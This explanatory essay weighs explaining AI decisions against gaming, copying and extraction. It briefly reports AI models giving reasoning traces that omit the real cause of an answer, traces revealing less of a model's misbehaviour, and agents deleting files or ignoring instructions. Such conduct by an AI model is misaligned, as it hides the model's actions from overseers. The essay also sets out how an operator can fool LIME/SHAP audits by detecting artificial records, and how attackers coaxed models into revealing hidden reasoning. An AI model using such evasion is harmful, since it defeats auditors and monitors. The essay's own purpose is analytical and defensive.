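Auditors who can't read a model directly often rely on LIME or SHAP, and a dishonest operator can exploit that. Suppose the lender secretly deducts 4 points from anyone who lives in a particular district. Its real score is then 3a + b + c − 4d, where d is 1 for residents and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with (3, 1, 2) scores 12 and gets the loan if they live elsewhere, but scores 8 and is refused if they live in the district.

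LIME and SHAP work by altering records and seeing how the model's output changes. The altered records often contain combinations that hardly ever occur in real life, such as a pensioner's age with a student's job. The lender can exploit this in three steps:

1. Train a second model to recognise artificial records.
2. Score records that look real with 3a + b + c − 4d.
3. Score records that look artificial with 3a + b + c.

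If the second model makes few mistakes, the auditor's report will show that the district hardly matters, while every real applicant from the district still loses 4 points.

In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) tried this attack and five others on models that detect phishing sites, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops. They picked one feature to hide in each case, which for the online shops was whether the web address was new. Before the attack, this feature ranked first in more than 60% of SHAP reports and third in every LIME report. After the attack, it ranked lower in the SHAP reports and dropped out of LIME's top five.

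| Method | What the attacker has to control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the scores of similar cases | The model's output | Hid the feature, but more aggressive swapping exposed it |
| Treat artificial records differently | The model | Hid or demoted the feature in every test |
| Retrain the model to mislead LIME | The model | Reduced the feature's importance, in one test from first place to third |
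| Choose the sample that SHAP uses for comparison | The audit data | Worked with some versions of SHAP but not others |
| Alter an input to mislead SHAP | One input | Hardly changed the ranking |
| Alter an input to mislead gradient-based explanations | One input | Failed on three collections, worked 8% of the time on the fourth |

Choosing the comparison sample is especially sneaky because the operator doesn't have to change the model or falsify any records. In the earlier SHAP report, the applicant with a = 1 got −3 for *a* because the average value of *a* in the sample was 2. If the lender gives the auditor a sample of real applicants whose average is 1.1, the same applicant gets 3 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.3, and *a* seems to hardly matter.

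An auditor can detect this by scoring the sample. If b and c still average 2, the sample's average score is 3 × 1.1 + 2 + 2 = 7.3, while applicants in general average 10. Mia and Pritom describe a similar statistical test, but the auditor needs access to the full data to run it.

The four methods that worked at least partly all require control over the model or the audit. The two that failed only alter an input, so an outsider could use them. This suggests that the people who produce an explanation are best placed to forge it. The last failure may be less meaningful than it looks, because Mia and Pritom had to write their own version of an attack whose inventors reported success rates of at least 97.5%.

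The hidden features were also technical, such as whether a website uses an encrypted connection. The same methods could hide a person's race or district, but these tests don't show how well those methods would work on loan records.

An operator that forges an explanation manipulates the public. A regulator may approve a biased model, and applicants from the district lose the evidence they need to complain. Keeping explanations secret wouldn't help those applicants, because the lender would still take 4 points off their scores.

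The auditor would do better to compare the decisions on real applicants who have similar values of a, b and c but live in different places. The lender can pass that check only by tampering with its records or treating the applicants fairly. A later section covers another possible check, technical proofs that an explanation is genuine.

### False explanations that people believe

A forged explanation also has to convince its readers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people exam questions, each with an AI system's answer and a short explanation. Each person saw 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones. A language model wrote all the explanations, using the same style to support right and wrong answers. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

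| Main reason for the rating | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

Participants named the explanation as their main reason about 65% of the time, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. The difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. Their own knowledge helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but they relied on it for only 20–25% of the answers.

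The most convincing false explanations sounded like an expert's, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional appeals were generally less convincing. Participants trusted wrong answers about one point less on easy questions than on hard ones, presumably because they could spot the mistakes themselves.

The study doesn't show how much the explanations added, because nobody saw the wrong answers without an explanation. Participants might have been just as bad at spotting them without one. Their average trust rating of about 4.5 was also only slightly above the middle of the scale, and they had nothing to lose by trusting a wrong answer. On the other hand, three quarters of the answers they saw were wrong, which may have made them more suspicious than people who use a system that is usually right.

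A refused loan applicant is more like the participants who relied on the explanation than those who relied on their own knowledge. Applicants know their income and debts but have no independent knowledge of how the lender's model weighs them, so they would probably find it hard to detect a fluent but false reason for the refusal.

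## Showing the reasoning of language models

A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many now write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Given the loan rule and the applicant with (1, 2, 3), a model might first write that 3 × 1 = 3, that 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, and that 8 is less than 10, and then answer "declined".

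A language model writes its trace the same way it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that the trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer. SHAP values, by contrast, come from a fixed formula, and anyone with access to the model can recompute them. A trace still looks like a better explanation than a SHAP report because it is in plain language and seems to cover every step.

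### Reasons that played no part in the answer

The trace influences the answer, because the model processes everything it has written so far before it picks each new token. A model that wrote 18 instead of 8 in the loan example would probably then approve the applicant. But each token also depends on a huge calculation inside the network that never appears as text, and that calculation can determine the answer.

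Suppose a user asks which of two builders to hire and mentions that their brother likes the first. The model might pick the first because of the brother's opinion but write a reasoning trace about prices and experience. Even if everything in the trace were true, the user would still be wrong about why the model chose that builder.

Researchers can check for this by removing the remark and asking again. If the model now picks the second builder, the remark mattered, and a trace that never mentioned it was incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability* uses such intervention tests as one of three ways to measure how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a trace. It found that the leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor.

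### Who gets to read the trace

Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can read the whole trace, because it is ordinary output. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so R1's traces are open to everybody. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their best models on their own servers, and by mid-2026 all three had stopped showing customers the raw traces. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) notes that owners of proprietary models often omit the trace or show only a high-level summary.

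OpenAI calls the hidden text "protected reasoning" and says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) that extracting it can reveal information withheld from the final answer. For instance, a model may work through a dangerous detail before leaving it out. Attackers have also used published safety reasoning to weaken models' refusals of harmful requests.

The company's other reason is that traces help outsiders reproduce the model's abilities, and developers' recent documents emphasize this reason most. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when a rival distils them without permission.

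Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that such copies are nearly as capable as the best models but reach the public without equally strong safeguards, so people could use them to cause serious harm in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) gives cyber safety as a reason to protect exact traces. Both companies would have a commercial reason to hide traces even if copies were harmless, since a rival that distils saves most of the time and cost of development. Because either motive would justify hiding traces, the decision to hide them doesn't show which one matters more.

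### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

A student model learns by predicting each token of the teacher's text, and training adjusts its weights when it predicts badly. A trace of 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 predictions to learn from, far more than a bare "declined" does, though some are much more useful than others. *Information-Preserving Reformulation* points out that traces contain a lot of self-talk, which is hard for students to predict but conveys little of the reasoning.

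A trace also breaks a hard problem into easier ones. Suppose the teacher multiplies 47 by 36. A student that sees only the answer, 1,692, has to work out how the teacher got there. If the trace shows that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282 and that the two add up to 1,692, the student can learn the procedure and write out the same kind of steps for other numbers.

Reasoning traces are unusual among explanations because they can be excellent training material for a rival even when they explain the model poorly to a user. A student model can learn from a trace that misreports how the teacher reached its answer, as long as the steps in it work. Someone copying the loan rule, by contrast, needs accurate SHAP values, because false ones lead to the wrong weights.

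Anthropic has compared training a student model on full reasoning traces with training one on summaries. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's October post, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A student trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. The student trained on full traces therefore failed about 30% fewer problems (8.6 ÷ 28.2).

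*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which student models learned coding and defensive security work. Those given exact reasoning traces outperformed those given summaries, even after some further training by trial and error.

These comparisons come close to measuring marginal leakage, but they measure only what a full trace adds over a summary. Anthropic's two scores don't show how well the student did before training or how much it would have learned from answers alone, so the full trace could add much more than 8.6 points. The scores do show that releasing only summaries doesn't prevent someone from training a capable student. Both companies also have an interest in showing that full traces are dangerous to release.

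### Copying on an industrial scale

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that one campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, was about nine times as large as the three February campaigns combined.

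| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What the campaign targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, computer use, and later the traces themselves |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | 151 million | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

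DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result provided training data, even though it wasn't Claude's original reasoning trace and might have had little to do with it. A developer can't entirely prevent this by hiding the trace, because a model that can explain its answers to students can also write explanations that are used to train another model.

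Most of the February exchanges were aimed at coding and tool use, and a rival can learn much of that from what the model does. Traces were a bigger part of the later campaigns. OpenAI says that the one it disrupted, which began in early July 2026, was designed to extract protected reasoning. The company had encrypted the reasoning, but the operators manipulated the model into reproducing it without breaking the encryption. This was possible because the model could read the encrypted text and would respond to the operators' prompts.

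The evidence that large-scale copying happened is stronger than the evidence of who did it. Anthropic says it traced accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other data about the requests, in DeepSeek's case to specific researchers. But Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked part of the campaign it disclosed to people associated with Moonshot. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, notes that Google and OpenAI also published evidence of systematic copying in the same month as Anthropic's first disclosure, so the claim of large-scale copying doesn't depend on one company.

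The US government has endorsed it too. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

Parts of the advisory are careless, though. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those models came out in August and September 2025, so either the list or the dates must be wrong.

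### Making traces harder to extract

Per-user limits do little against these campaigns. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. When Anthropic bans an account, the resellers who provide access replace it, and one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Developers have therefore tried to stop the model from repeating its reasoning. 许 describes several of Anthropic's measures. On some of its newest models, accounts created after August 2026 can't edit a conversation's history, a method attackers had been using to extract earlier reasoning. Older models can't read the reasoning traces of newer ones. Two classifiers screen for extraction attempts and block them, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since late September.

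Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have reduced the reasoning tokens distillers extract by a factor of 10 to 100, or about 90% to 99% (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). This estimate presumably covers only the extraction that Anthropic can recognise. Even with that reduction, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still collect as many reasoning tokens as 1.5 to 15 million exchanges yielded before.

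OpenAI made similar changes. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's service now discards the hidden reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message, and it checks for leaked reasoning in the instructions that the model sends to other software. In the company's internal tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

If each attempt costs 10 cents, a trace costs about 19 cents on average from the older model (0.10 ÷ 0.54) and $50 from the newer one (0.10 ÷ 0.002). Someone who wants a single trace can still get it, but a rival that needs millions would probably give up or look for a better method. The 0.2% rate applies to the attacks OpenAI tried, and attackers who know about the new defences will try others.

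The safeguards also affect honest customers. Anthropic's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but if that applies to each request, a million legitimate requests could lead to as many as 1,000 wrongful blocks, which customers pay for. Some developers have had to rewrite software that relied on editing conversations. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, and warns that distillers will move to less protected models unless other companies turn them away too.

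### Making traces harder to learn from

A provider can also show customers a trace but alter it so that a student learns less from it. The best-known method, antidistillation sampling, changes the probabilities the teacher uses to choose each token. Suppose the teacher would pick one word with a probability of 0.6 and another with a probability of 0.4, and the first would be more useful to a student. If the method halves the weight on the first word, the weights become 0.3 and 0.4, so the teacher picks the first word 43% of the time and the second 57%. Over thousands of tokens, these small changes make the trace worse for training.

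These defences can also make the reasoning trace harder to read. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that stronger protection of this kind often comes with notably less accurate answers and less natural language. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes models that still gave the right answer while their traces filled up with meaningless tokens and a mixture of languages. A developer that checked only the answers would miss this damage, but a user who could check the answer only by following the trace would lose the explanation entirely. The same paper proposes training a small add-on to the model, with adjustable strength, to keep the traces fluent.

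Copiers can also clean their data. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that simple filtering, or asking a small language model to flag suspicious traces, defeats earlier protections. Its own, subtler method removes only the sentences that matter most to the model's reasoning and answer. Student models trained on the remaining text did worse. A careful user would probably also most want to read the removed sentences, so this protection works partly by making the explanation less complete.

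Rewriting the trace after the model has finished may do less damage. *Information-Preserving Reformulation* found that its rewritten traces disrupted distillation while keeping the original information, judging by wording, meaning and the opinions of human readers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses a second language model to rewrite the trace, and can also hide a watermark in it. If signs of the watermark turn up in a rival's model, the developer has better evidence of copying than a pattern of suspicious accounts, though the watermark doesn't prevent the copying.

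The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, but they also say that distillers already use quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A customer whom the developer wrongly suspects is less likely to check and would get a worse response without knowing it, whereas a blocked customer would at least know that something had gone wrong.

### What users and researchers lose

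Suppose a user asks a model whether they can afford a car, and the model leaves out insurance. A full trace lists the costs the model counted, so the user can notice that insurance is missing. They couldn't notice this from a summary stating only that the model added up the monthly costs and compared them with the user's income.

The loss is greater when the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself. O’Shei argues that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to work out what an agent did. He thinks the reasoning trace isn't completely reliable, but that it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and that seeing it can let someone stop the agent before it does damage. The developer could watch for this too, but may not know what the customer wanted.

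Not every user would benefit from seeing the trace. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues described earlier, people who relied on an AI system's explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. A long trace of plausible steps could have the same effect on a reader who can't check them. People with enough expertise to find the mistakes lose the most when traces are hidden, and they include many of the programmers who use these models at work.

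When a developer hides a model's reasoning traces, outside researchers can't use them to study failures. If a hosted model deletes a customer's files, researchers can see what it did but not what it wrote beforehand. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets OpenAI uses to measure how much traces reveal, along with code for scoring the results. Outsiders can run these evaluations on models with public weights, but they have to rely on the developer's own results for a model with hidden traces.

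### Hidden from customers but not from the developer

A developer that hides all reasoning traces from the public can still read them and supervise the model closely, because its own servers produce the text. It can have another model check every trace for signs of cheating or sabotage before the customer sees the answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning traces as an imperfect and fragile chance to catch a model's intention to misbehave. The paper has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers.

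Guan and colleagues measure a monitor's success with g-mean², which is the share of bad cases it catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every bad case but scores 0 because it clears none of the harmless ones.

Apart from concerns about copying, another argument for keeping reasoning traces secret is that it can help with supervision. If customers read the traces, the developer has a reason to train the model to keep them polite and tidy, which could teach the model to leave out passages that would have revealed a problem. A developer that keeps the raw traces private can avoid this training and show customers a cleaned-up summary. But the public then has to trust the company to read the traces and act on what it finds, unless it also gives outside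 auditors access, which a later section discusses.

#### How much traces still reveal

This assumes that the trace contains useful information. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their traces when asked to. The company took this as good news, since a model that can't control its trace probably can't hide misbehaviour from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but that control declined quickly with more training after the initial stage and with more time to think.

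More recently, OpenAI's safety report on its Astra model found that Astra's traces contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post that quotes the report, predicts that within a year, monitoring traces will very likely no longer serve the purpose OpenAI now relies on it for.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, interviewed 25 experts for its report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The report examines whether oversight in general will remain effective as models improve, and what could weaken it.

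Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry worry that larger models, or changes in training methods or data, could make reasoning traces less informative. If they are right, a developer may have to choose between a more capable model and one that is easier to supervise.

If traces become less informative, customers will lose less when a developer hides them, and the developer will learn less from reading them. Rivals might also eventually gain less from copying them, but that hasn't happened yet, judging by the 8.6 points that full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 added to a student model's score.

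## When law requires disclosure and when it allows secrecy

Language-model developers can mostly decide who reads their models' reasoning. Lenders and public bodies have less choice, because laws in Europe and the United States entitle people to reasons when a system turns them down. Organisations often object that giving reasons would help cheats or competitors, and courts have had to decide when that justifies withholding them.

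### A phone contract in Vienna

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The leading case on what this phrase means is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began with a phone contract costing €10 a month.

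A mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had scored her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told CK little more than that it had given some of her social and demographic data equal weight. The Vienna court handling her case noted that the information she received suggested very good credit, which contradicted the rating.

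The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert listed the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value, among other things. The list also included the scores that the same formula had produced over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer. This information would have given CK a working copy of the model without her having to query it.

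The Court of Justice held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, in terms that let them understand which of their data it used. A complex formula doesn't satisfy this right, and neither does a description of every step, because neither is concise and easy to understand. A company can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining. The court also quoted official guidelines that don't necessarily require a company to disclose its full algorithm.

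The judges reached this conclusion by considering what a customer can understand, not what a cheat could exploit. They suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have altered the result. As the loan rule showed, how much this kind of counterfactual explanation reveals depends on its form. A letter describing changes to every feature and one describing a change to *a* alone both seem to fit the Court's suggestion, so a lender worried about copying can probably comply by sending the second, which reveals less.

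The explanation must describe what the company actually did, so a lender that secretly deducts points for living in a particular district can't lawfully leave this out. Catching a lender that does so is harder. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation, since companies could otherwise supply false ones. The Court of Justice confirmed that she can see her own data and credit profile, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why its two ratings differed, but it didn't give her a right to the formula or the list of scores. Much of the checking is therefore left to regulators, who can demand any information they need for their work.

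### Who decides what stays secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person gets to see. The Court also rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

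This arrangement makes sense for security. Regulators' staff must by law keep the formula confidential, so showing it to them adds only a few people who know it. The company also has to defend its claim to somebody who can look at the formula.

The ruling deals with trade secrets and other people's personal data, and doesn't mention gaming. But a lender that fears gaming could try to use the same route by claiming that its scoring rule is a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring rule might well qualify if cheats could make it useless once they knew it.

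The GDPR right applies only to fully automated decisions, so it may not apply where a person makes a real decision with some help from a model. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, an earlier ruling largely stops lenders from avoiding the right by having a clerk sign off on each credit agency score. Under that ruling, the score itself counts as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

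### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The European Union's AI Act (2024) partly fills that gap. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system (the deployer) to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, but not where another EU law already provides it. EU or national law can also create exceptions.

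Article 13 separately requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to give deployers enough information to interpret the output. The provider's instructions must also state how accurate and robust the system is, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it less so. The public has no right to these instructions under Article 13. This is good for security, because a list of the conditions under which a lender's model fails would help someone trying to cheat it more than most refusal letters would.

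Article 15 requires the same systems to resist attack, and mentions data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Lawmakers evidently thought a system could be both explainable and secure, but both articles require only an "appropriate" level, which gives providers a lot of discretion.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment from July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

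| Duty | Who gets the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Users | 2 August 2026 |
| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | The affected person | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Transparency and security for uses such as credit and benefits (Articles 13 and 15) | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products | Deployers | 2 August 2028 |

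Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes the first of these duties as applying regardless of the system's risk level. The duty requires telling people that they are talking to a chatbot but doesn't require explaining why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

The amendment postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86. A refused applicant who invokes the article before December 2027 may therefore be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives a private lender a reason to leave an old model alone, even if a redesign would make it harder to game.

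#### Fraud filters and benefit checks

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Article 86 therefore doesn't require a bank to explain why its fraud filter held a transfer, although the GDPR may still apply if the decision was fully automated. The exemption fits the case for secrecy quite well, because a fixed fraud threshold is one of the few rules that a thief can easily exploit as soon as they know it.

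Benefits offices don't get this exemption. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of examples, classifies as high-risk a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, even if an official then investigates. The Commission reasons that a flag can delay, suspend or stop payments. That's a good reason to give claimants an explanation, though a bank's filter can also leave someone without money for weeks.

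Another of the Commission's examples might create a security problem. A support tool that tells loan applicants how particular answers could affect their chances isn't high-risk, as long as it plays no part in the assessment. But the tool would be useful to someone trying to copy the lender's rule, because it answers their queries without a real application. Article 15 would require the scoring model to resist such copying, but wouldn't apply to the tool.

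### A Dutch fraud detector that the judges couldn't inspect

Public bodies have been the most open in arguing that disclosure helps people game a system. SyRI, a Dutch government system, linked records from different agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It could use 17 categories of data, and agencies could keep a "risk report" on someone for two years without telling them. Civil-society groups sued the state over it.

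The state refused to reveal SyRI's model or risk indicators because, as The Hague District Court (2020) put it, "citizens could then adjust their conduct accordingly". It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records, but gave the judges no way to verify this.

If that account was accurate, the argument for secrecy is weaker, because a cheat who learned that SyRI looked for discrepancies would still have to make several agencies' records agree. Knowing exactly which discrepancies counted would help more, but the state gave the court no way to judge how much. Applying Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for harmful gaming requires this kind of detail, such as whether people can change the indicators and how difficult or expensive that would be.

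The judges accepted the state's figures on fraud, which included between half a billion and a billion euros of welfare fraud, and agreed that there was a pressing need to fight it. They still struck down the legislation because it lacked the safeguards needed to justify such an intrusion into private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

Rechtenadvies (2020), a Dutch legal blog, explains that the law had to provide either insight into the model and its indicators or other safeguards to compensate for the lack of insight. The court might therefore have accepted a secret model if, say, an independent inspector had been able to examine it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020), the court wasn't persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked.

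Privacy First reports that the government didn't appeal, so the ruling is final. The court ordered the government to stop using SyRI but didn't require it to publish the model, so nobody found out whether publication would have led citizens to adjust their conduct.

### A French benefits score that became public

Cnaf, France's national family-benefits fund, eventually published its model, which scores claimants to decide whose files to check. The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that the fund has overpaid someone, according to a court application that Amnesty International (2024) published in English. An older version worked much like the loan rule. It added up coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 and then converted the total into a score, according to a parliamentary question on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

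Another member of parliament asked the responsible minister for the code and a full list of the variables. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government warned of what ill-intentioned people might do if no precautions were taken, and said that increasingly sophisticated frauds could get round many of the checks. It also argued that an inspection doesn't affect the benefits of people who cooperate and whose files are in order.

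The frauds suggest that some cheats study the system. But they had learned to get round the checks while the code in use was still secret, so the frauds aren't good evidence that secrecy works. The government could have made a stronger case by citing Colombia, where officials manipulated poverty scores once they had the formula.

In November 2023, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net published an analysis of the older score's source code and accused the fund of discriminating against the poorest claimants. The code gave critics evidence they could take to court. In October 2024, the group and its allies brought a case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. By January 2026, 25 organisations were asking for a ban on the scoring, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), and the French ombudsman had told the court that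 the algorithm was discriminatory.

The anti-racism network ENAR (2026) notes that Cnaf had earlier refused to release the code it was using. But in minutes published by Cnaf (2025), its own ethics committee recommended giving the public a clear account of the model and its effects, to reduce suspicion and allow an informed debate.

On 15 January 2026, Cnaf published the code of a new model that it was just putting into use. Five days later, according to its opponent La Quadrature du Net (2026), it filed a brief defending the secrecy of the disputed algorithm's code and didn't mention that it had published the new model's code. The brief may have been about the previous model, but the code of a model that Cnaf had just replaced would be less useful to a cheat than the code it had just published.

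#### What publication could cost

Cnaf doesn't seem to have regretted publishing the code, which it was still presenting in April as part of its ethical approach (Cnaf, 2026). There are also reasons to expect limited damage. Before the new model came in, checks prompted by the score accounted for 26% of the frauds the fund detected (Cnaf, 2026). Unless the new model's share is much larger, a cheat who kept their score low would still face the checks that find most of the fraud. And if the score mainly picks out disadvantaged people, as the campaigners say, it relies partly on circumstances that claimants can't easily change.

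Any damage will be hard to measure by comparing fraud before and after publication, because France has also been changing how people report their income. Since 2024, claimants of some benefits have had to declare a standard amount printed on their payslips, which leaves less room for mistakes and probably for lies. Fraud could therefore fall even if some people were using the code to avoid inspections.

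### American refusal letters

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused loan applicants a right to reasons. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that sets out the details, the lender must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or didn't score enough points. But it doesn't have to reveal its formula or explain how or why a particular factor counted against the applicant. The official commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

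If this rule applied to the lender in the earlier example, the lender might just name *a* as the main reason in its letter to the applicant with (1, 2, 3). A copier would learn that *a* matters, but not that its weight is 3 or that the cut-off is 10. The applicant would know to work on *a*, but not whether to raise it by 0.1 or by 2. With the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested, the applicant would know how much to raise *a*, but a copier would also learn where one point on the decision boundary lies.

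A lender can't avoid giving reasons by using a model that nobody understands, because Regulation B has no exception for complicated models. The lender would have to find a way to work out the principal reasons or use a simpler model. The applicant would still have to rely on the lender to be honest in the letter, since they couldn't recalculate the score.

### What California lets AI developers redact

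California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It requires the large developers among them to publish a framework describing, at least in outline, how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. It doesn't entitle anyone to an explanation of a model's answer.

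Developers can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A company could therefore disclose that it screens for attempts to extract its model's reasoning but black out the phrases that trigger the screen.

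This is a reasonable compromise because outsiders can judge whether a company has thought about a risk, while attackers don't get the details they would need to plan around the defence. But the developer is the first to decide what to remove, and could cite "cybersecurity" to hide an embarrassing gap. Because the developer must keep the original, investigators can at least compare it with the published version.

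### Who gets to know what

| Regime | The affected person | A regulator or court | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | An explanation of their own decision, and their data | Whatever the company claims is protected | No right to the model |
| AI Act, once fully in force | The main elements of the decision | Documentation on the system | Notice that they are dealing with AI |
| SyRI before the ruling | No automatic notice of a risk report | Nothing the judges could verify | Notice that a project had started |
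| Cnaf since January 2026 | The same code as everyone else | The same code, plus evidence in the lawsuit | The source code |
| US lending rules | The principal reasons | Access through supervision or a lawsuit | No right to the model |
| California's frontier-AI law | The same as the public | Incident reports and risk summaries | A safety framework, possibly redacted |

Only Cnaf published the complete rule, and it chose to do so during a lawsuit. The general laws on loans and benefits give individuals enough information to challenge a decision and leave closer inspection to officials. This limits what attackers learn, but it protects the public only if those officials have the time and expertise to test a model.

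The regimes differ most in how they treat an organisation that wants to withhold information. Under the GDPR, a company that claims a trade secret has to show it to a regulator or judge, who decides what must be disclosed. In California, the developer redacts the information itself and explains the redaction. The Dutch state lost a case in which it wanted to withhold its model even from the judges.

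## Ways to explain a model while limiting what an attacker gains

An organisation that has to explain its decisions can still choose how much detail to give, how people get it and who sees the whole model. It can also change the model so that knowing its decision rule is less useful to someone trying to cheat. Each measure stops only some attacks, and most reduce accuracy, cost money or make the explanation worse.

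### Changing the explanation

Model owners can make an explanation less precise before releasing it. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) capped extreme importance scores (clipping), set weak ones to zero (masking) and then added random noise. For example, clipping the scores (−3, 0.1, 1) at 2 gives (−2, 0.1, 1), masking then gives (−2, 0, 1), and adding noise might give (−1.8, 0.2, 0.9). This hides the unusually large scores and faint patterns that can distinguish training records from others. For methods with adjustable settings, such as SHAP and LIME, the researchers instead searched for settings that leaked less, such as dividing a picture into fewer pieces.

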